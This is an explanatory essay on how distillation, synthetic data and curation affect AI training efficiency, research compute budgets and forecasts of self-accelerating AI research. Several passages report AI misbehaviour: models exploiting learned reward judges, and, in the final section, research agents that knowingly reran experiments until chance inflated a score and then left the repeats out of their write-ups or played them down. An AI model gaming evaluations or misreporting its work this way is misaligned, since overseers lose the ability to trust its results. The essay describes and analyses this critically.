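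Mathematical proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers. Microsoft AI rewrote proof problems as questions with checkable answers where it could, and dropped the rest, because marking proofs directly might have required a stronger AI judge. Essays, business advice and research plans have no answer key.

For such tasks, labs train a model to judge the answers, and its mistakes become part of the teaching signal. DeepSeek avoided learned judges when it trained R1-Zero to reason, because models find ways to get high scores from them without solving the problem. In one check of safety training, Microsoft AI's reward model scored 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's policies at 3 out of 5 or higher. The lab therefore let a separate safety judge override it.

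NVIDIA observed that larger and more capable models exploit a judge's weaknesses more, especially when the judge is smaller. It therefore built the judge from its largest model, which reduces the problem but can't make the judge stronger than the lab's best model. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge on tasks that are hard to verify, guided by written criteria and a small number of human judgements. This may work where judging is easier than writing, but the model could also miss the kinds of error it tends to make.

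### Losing variety

Training on successful attempts makes a model more likely to repeat the same few approaches, which is a problem because RLVR depends on occasional lucky successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If the attempts are all nearly identical, the chance stays close to 1%.

To prevent this, Microsoft AI measured how spread out the model's predictions were during reinforcement learning and adjusted training to keep that spread near a target. It also found that self-distillation on attempts from a range of strong checkpoints, rather than only the final one, left the model better able to improve afterwards, probably because the attempts were more varied. Using far more than a million attempts brought little benefit and risked narrowing the model's behaviour.

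Such measures slow the loss of variety but don't create new ideas. MiMo-V2-Flash's specialists made it better at mathematics and programming, but its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2 after merging. The teacher for creative writing was a copy of the student, so the drop probably came from training in the other subjects.

### Model collapse

The most extreme concern is that models trained on their own output will get steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the original variety and added its own errors.

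When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand words. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't recover it from that sample, and neither can its successors.

The result depends on discarding the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that a simple linear model's error keeps growing with each generation if new synthetic data replaces the old data. If every generation instead trains on the real data plus all the synthetic data so far, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value.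 They found a similar contrast in experiments with language models.

Labs can avoid this kind of collapse by keeping their human text, as any serious lab would. Microsoft AI, for example, mixed ordinary mid-training data into some rounds of self-distillation because the model was otherwise losing its ability to handle long documents. RLVR also differs from the collapse experiments because a check removes many errors before the next round of training. A faulty check is a greater danger than collapse because it can reward the same error in every round, however much human text the lab has kept.

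## Do these gains make AI research experiments cheaper?

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release, so using less compute for final runs saves them little. If final runs take 10% of research compute, cutting their compute fivefold frees only 8% of the total. It matters much more whether distillation, synthetic data and curation reduce the compute needed to try out new ideas.

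### Where research compute goes

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. For MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), they took total research spending from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of final runs from each released model's training compute, chip speed and typical rental prices.

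| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

The percentages are rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports of documents that the company had shown investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Without that assumption, the share of final runs would be about 12%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train.

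Besides experiments, "everything else" includes models that the companies never released and the generation of synthetic data. When a lab's own model writes training text, the cost is therefore not counted in the final run, and most measures of progress also leave it out. The table also counts money rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, well-prepared training run, so their share of the FLOP is probably lower than their share of the spending.

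A company that learns from its rivals' models and papers should need fewer experiments and spend more of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI doesn't. Both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and Epoch AI concludes that copying the leaders hasn't removed the need for experiments.

### Experiments on abilities that models already have

Many experiments study abilities that models already have, rather than trying to create new ones. A researcher might compare two ways of rewarding a model for fixing software, or test a method for spotting errors in a model's reasoning. These experiments need a model that can already program or reason, and a small distilled model may be good enough.

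Suppose a reinforcement learning experiment takes a million attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Generating the attempts and training on them takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 27 billion parameters and 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one with 4 billion. If Gemma 3 4B is as good for the experiment as Gemma 2 27B, using it reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly seven.

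The gain here is 7× rather than the 22× difference in the two models' pre-training compute, because the researcher starts from a finished model and doesn't repeat its pre-training. The saving comes from the student's smaller size, and it shrinks if the student writes longer answers, as newer models often do.

In this case, distillation appears to save compute overall, even counting the compute it uses, if enough people use the student. If Gemma 3 4B's teacher had 27 billion parameters, training the student and running the teacher took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Each experiment saves 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so about 340 experiments would save as much compute as distillation used. Outside researchers can download the model without using any of that compute themselves.

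Results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning did little for its small models and worked well only on larger ones. A distilled model may also already have the behaviour being studied. For example, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned to check its own work from R1's outputs, so it is of little use for testing whether a new reward teaches that behaviour.

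### Comparing architectures, optimizers and data

Before a large training run, a lab compares small models trained with and without each proposed change to the architecture, optimizer or training text. Training these models with a teacher would improve all of them, but it could also hide the difference between them.

Suppose a new architecture lowers a small model's loss from 2.40 to 2.34 in ordinary training. With a strong teacher, the old and new versions might reach 2.31 and 2.30. Both versions learn patterns from the teacher that the new architecture would have learned faster by itself, and the remaining difference of 0.01 could easily be noise. If the lab drops the architecture because of this result, it loses the architecture's benefit when it trains its largest model, for which it has no teacher.

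Data is even easier to misjudge this way. If a teacher has learned a lot of chemistry, some of it reaches the student through the teacher's probabilities, so the text under test looks adequate even when it contains little chemistry. A teacher can also bias a comparison between designs. Ma and colleagues found that a teacher with a different training history from its student could do harm, so a new design might lose only because the available teacher suits the old one.

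This argument is based on how distillation works. A direct test would be to rank the same ten or twenty changes with and without a teacher and check how often the order changed.

Microsoft AI has seen a related problem with leaked test questions. Public benchmarks and their solutions appear on GitHub and elsewhere on the web, and in some of its experiments, data meant to improve programming also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge. The company removed whole sites and near-copies of test questions from its training data, but it considers these methods imperfect and relies on private tests. Text from a teacher model trained on the same benchmarks could reintroduce the problem.

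Experiments that compare model designs should include a teacher only when the company plans to distil its final model, because it then needs to know which design makes the best student. This applies to small models like Gemma 3 4B, but not to the largest model a lab can train.

### What a test without a teacher requires

Microsoft AI says it tests changes by training a "scaling ladder", a series of models that share one design and differ in size. Every model in a ladder gets the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 for architecture tests. The lab compares the whole series with a baseline series, and any change it accepts becomes part of the next baseline.

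By the 6ND rule, the sizes Microsoft AI lists would need this much compute at 100 tokens per parameter:

| Layers | Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the final pre-training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.37 billion | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| 18 | 0.76 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
| 24 | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.02% |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.06% |
| 36 | 4.0 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 0.15% |
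| 42 | 6.1 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| 66 | 21.7 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.5% |
| 78 | 35.6 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 12% |

The six smallest models together take 0.6% of the final run's compute, so about 165 such ladders would use as much as the final run. Adding the 66-layer model raises the compute for one ladder to about 5% of the final run's. The final run used about 865 tokens per parameter, and a lab that wanted to test a change at that ratio would need nearly nine times as much compute for each model.

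To compare the two series, Microsoft AI fits a curve to the baseline's losses:

L = f(C) = A × C^(−α) + E

If a candidate reaches loss L′ with compute C′, its efficiency gain is

EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

Here f⁻¹(L′) is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. An EG of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute. EG is the same compute efficiency gain as before, measured at a particular scale.

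Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.400 at 10²¹ FLOP and 2.001 at 10²³, with E = 1.6 and α = 0.15. A candidate reaches 2.380 and 1.997. At the smaller scale,

EG = ((2.400 − 1.6) / (2.380 − 1.6))^(1/0.15) = 1.18

At the larger scale, the same calculation gives 1.07, so the candidate is still better but has lost more than half of its advantage. If the lab had tested only at 10²¹ FLOP, it would have expected to save about 15% of the final run's compute (1 − 1/1.18).

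Microsoft AI says that the benefits of new designs and new datasets often shrink like this as compute grows. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as likewise saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". One reason, also seen in data filtering, is that a change may help with a weakness that small models have and large ones don't.

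The gain also depends on what the lab measures. Microsoft AI found that raising the number of experts in its mixture-of-experts model from 256 to 1,024 gave an efficiency gain (EG) of about 1.35 on its weighted average of tests, but only about 1.13 on languages other than English. In another comparison, an alternative layout needed slightly less arithmetic than the company's own (an EG of 1.03) but took longer to train (an EG of 0.82 when measured in hours).

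Better data reduces the compute needed for a ladder only if the lab can now learn from a smaller model what it used to learn from a larger one. The compute for each model depends on its size and its number of training tokens, whatever the quality of the text, so better text on its own gives the lab better small models for the same compute.

Microsoft AI points out that multiple-choice benchmarks like MMLU are of little use until a model has learned to answer multiple-choice questions, which happens only at surprisingly large scale. Synthetic questions and answers could teach a small model the format early and make the benchmark usable sooner, but then a change in the data might raise the score only by teaching the format. Microsoft AI avoids this problem by measuring loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, which works for models of any size and needs only forward passes.

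### Experiments at the frontier

Some ideas can't be tested on small models. Epoch AI cites training on human feedback and training models to reason. Both would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, though they became very important for much larger ones. The ideas could have come from small experiments, but researchers had to try them at scale to learn that they worked.

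Distillation can make later work on an idea cheaper. Once DeepSeek had trained R1, anyone could study long chains of reasoning in a distilled student with 1.5 billion parameters. Training R1 was the expensive experiment, and distillation couldn't make it cheaper because no such student existed yet.

A lab trying to build a model better than any that exists has no stronger teacher for its final run, or for trial runs just below that size. It can use substitutes, such as its own models' checked attempts and merged specialist models, but producing them takes the lab's own compute.

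Better data filters and architectures help at the frontier because they don't require a stronger model. But, as with a ladder of progressively larger trial runs, a trial that uses 5% of the final run's compute still uses 5% after the method improves, unless the lab decides it can learn enough from a smaller trial.

### How far the whole budget stretches

Suppose a share s of a lab's experiment compute goes to experiments that a gain of g makes cheaper, and the rest goes to experiments that it doesn't affect. After the improvement, the same set of experiments needs a fraction (1 − s) + s/g of the old compute. The overall gain is therefore

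1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. For a fivefold gain and some larger ones, it gives:

| Share of compute affected (s) | g = 5 | g = 25 | No limit on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 1.9× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.8× | 4.3× | 5× |

If a fivefold gain applies to half the compute, the budget goes 1.7 times as far. The unaffected experiments, which are the expensive ones at the frontier, then make up 83% of the compute still needed, so a second fivefold gain in the same place adds only another 15%.

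The share has to be measured in compute rather than in number of experiments. A lab might run a thousand small experiments on distilled models and three large trials without a teacher model, and the three trials could still use most of the compute.

If the lab has to make its own student models, the total also includes the compute used to make them. If that takes a tenth of the old experiment budget, then with s = 0.5 and g = 5 the gain falls from 1.7× to 1 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 1.4×.

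The formula also assumes that the lab needs the same mix of experiments as before. If small experiments can replace large ones, researchers will run more of the small ones, and the benefit will be larger than the formula gives. It will be smaller if a fivefold increase in small experiments only produces more ideas waiting for a large trial. The value of the extra experiments therefore depends on how well the ladder predicts the results of large models from those of small ones.

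No lab has published its value of s. The nearest figures come from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-led research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A breakdown by run size and use of a teacher would be more useful here than one by the purpose of the work and who led it.

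### What forecasts of automated research assume

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed itself up once AI systems can do AI research. Better methods would produce better or more numerous AI researchers, who would find still better methods, even on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI explains that most models of this process depend on one number, the returns to research, r. If cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of training methods rises by a factor of 2^r:

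efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

In the simplest version of the model, doubling efficiency lets a lab run twice as much AI research on the same chips. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. If r = 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows. The threshold between acceleration and slowdown is r = 1, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of it.

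Forecasters estimate r from the past by comparing two growth rates:

r = log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in cumulative effort)

The rate of efficiency progress therefore goes straight into the forecast. Suppose cumulative research effort triples every year, an invented figure that puts r exactly at the threshold when efficiency also triples:

| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
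|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5× | 1.46 | 0.72 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 0.47 |
| 16× | 2.52 | 0.35 |

These rates all lie within the range of serious estimates of yearly progress, yet they give opposite forecasts.

### The argument that catch-up rates mislead

The case against using the higher rates has four steps:

1. Forecasts of self-accelerating research depend on how fast efficiency has improved.
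2. The highest estimates, of 10× a year or more, mostly measure catch-up progress.
3. Part of catch-up progress comes from training on stronger models' outputs, which doesn't raise what the largest run can reach.
4. Research that accelerates itself needs frontier progress, because the AI researchers have to become better than any that already exist.

If all four hold, a forecast that uses a catch-up rate overstates r.

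The first step is safe because the dependence on past rates follows from the definition of r. The second step describes the direct method fairly well, since that method follows the cheapest models at each level of ability. It describes Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year less accurately, because that estimate is for the most capable models at each date.

The third step is right in principle, but the size of the effect is unknown. Leaving out openly distilled models barely changed Ho and colleagues' estimates, but undisclosed distillation and synthetic data could have affected the remaining models.

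The process does not depend entirely on frontier progress, because AI researchers can also become more numerous. If distillation produces a model that does the same research with a fifth of the compute, a lab can run five times as many copies without any gain in ability. Epoch AI notes, however, that this depends on the compute needed to run a model, which is separate from the compute needed to train it. This version of the argument should therefore use the rate at which the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls. *The Price of Progress* estimated that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, prices fell about 3× a year, well below the highest catch-up rates for training. It is also unclear how far a thousand copies of last year's AI researcher can replace a single better one.

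### The case for a higher rate

Epoch AI reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue the opposite. Existing estimates of r use the old figure of 3× a year, which Eth and Davidson consider too low. Epoch AI's own best guess is now 10×, and it says the correction should raise r several-fold. By the definition above, with research effort unchanged, the correction multiplies r by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. That is less than several-fold, but still enough to move many estimates from below 1 to well above it.

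Some of the increase is real even for frontier models. The 3× figure excluded post-training, and reinforcement learning on checked answers has improved the strongest models as well as the small ones. Epoch AI also thinks progress may have sped up recently, but if so, a forecaster can't combine the new rate with research effort figures from the slower years.

Direct measurements of the frontier avoid the argument about catch-up, and two labs have recently published some. OpenAI released the pre-training losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. A small model catching up with an old one can't produce a trend like this.

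However, both more compute and better methods lower the best model's loss. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests an ordinary explanation for the jump, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and a backlog of compute within a few months. If so, the recent rate of improvement is weak evidence about future progress.

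Loss also misses much of post-training because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. It also reports that progress in OpenAI's measured abilities didn't speed up as much as progress in its loss. Forecasters therefore still have no clean frontier rate to put into the formula.

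### The compute bottleneck

Epoch AI raises a different objection to high values of r. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from a few changes whose benefit grew as developers used more training compute. Forecasts that attribute all of this gain to research effort would then overstate the effect of research.

Suppose efficiency grows 10× a year, but a factor of 4 of that appears only because training runs are getting bigger. Research then accounts for the remaining 2.5×, and r in the example above drops from 2.1 to 0.83, below the threshold. An AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips would get only the 2.5× gain.

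The compute needed for experiments is a second bottleneck. Some forecasting models include it, but according to Epoch AI, none includes the growth of training runs as a source of efficiency gains. If new methods have to be tested at large scale, a lab that added many automated researchers but no chips would soon have more ideas than it could test.

The evidence that gains depend on scale comes from architectures and from the balance between model size and training text, so it may not apply to better data. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might speed up progress by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, without larger training runs. But it adds that gains from data could depend on scale too. The filtering experiments give some support to that doubt, since the benefit of a strict filter shrank as compute grew.

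Anthropic's recent disclosure looks like evidence against a strong bottleneck. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much.

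But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If a larger model helped to train the smaller ones, the smaller models' training compute would also understate the total compute needed to create them. The disclosure would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic said which of its models had teachers and how much compute those teachers used.

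Epoch AI's author thinks the bottlenecks are probably strong, but not strong enough to rule out rapid acceleration. The author gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in one year.

### Can each new model teach the next round of experiments?

A lab can use every new frontier model as a teacher. It distils the model into small students, runs experiments on them, and uses the results to train a better frontier model, which it then distils into better students. So even if no stronger teacher exists for the frontier run, one always exists for the small experiments that come after it.

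This is a good reason to think distillation can help frontier developers as well as followers. But repeated distillation only maintains the saving as the frontier advances and doesn't multiply it. Suppose each student has a tenth as many parameters as its teacher, so experiments on the student take about a tenth as much compute as experiments on the frontier model. The next student is more capable, but it still has a tenth as many parameters as its new teacher, so the saving is still 10×, not 100×.

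In the formula for self-accelerating research, a constant saving like this makes every step faster by the same factor. It doesn't change r, so it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates or slows down. A forecast that treats each new round of distillation as a new efficiency gain would count the same advantage repeatedly.

Each round also has to wait for a new frontier run, which takes months and has no stronger teacher. The student models are useful mainly for experiments on existing abilities. To compare architectures and data, the lab still needs small models trained without a teacher, or at least a way to check that the teacher hasn't changed how the options rank.

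To change r, distillation would have to produce a larger gain in each round than in the last, for example if better teachers made it possible to use ever smaller students. There is some evidence that small models are improving quickly. But students a hundred times smaller than their teachers seem to lose a lot of knowledge, so the ratio of teacher size to student size can't rise forever.

### Agents that tried to invent a training method

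These forecasts also assume that AI can do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In this recent technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, without a stronger teacher. The two main models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper on the technique and had no internet access.

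The agents each got 3,000 GPU hours, about a sixth of what Alibaba used for a single reinforcement learning run on its 8-billion-parameter model. Each agent had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and removed score increases that came from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

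Newer models had probably been trained on the paper, so the test was easier for them and no longer measured invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. They also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

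Prime Intellect got a similar result when it let agents improve an optimizer in small training runs. The best ingredients all resembled published methods, and the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents tested on longer projects gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

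A few tasks and one technique are a narrow basis for judging AI research in general. Epoch AI's test also revealed a problem that cheaper experiments could make worse. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

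Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 4 runs will beat the method's true mean by about 1.0 point, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. If each run took a fifth of the compute, an agent could do 20 runs instead of 4 with the same total compute and nearly double the false improvement by reporting the best one. The lab would then have to use some of the saved compute to repeat the experiment properly.
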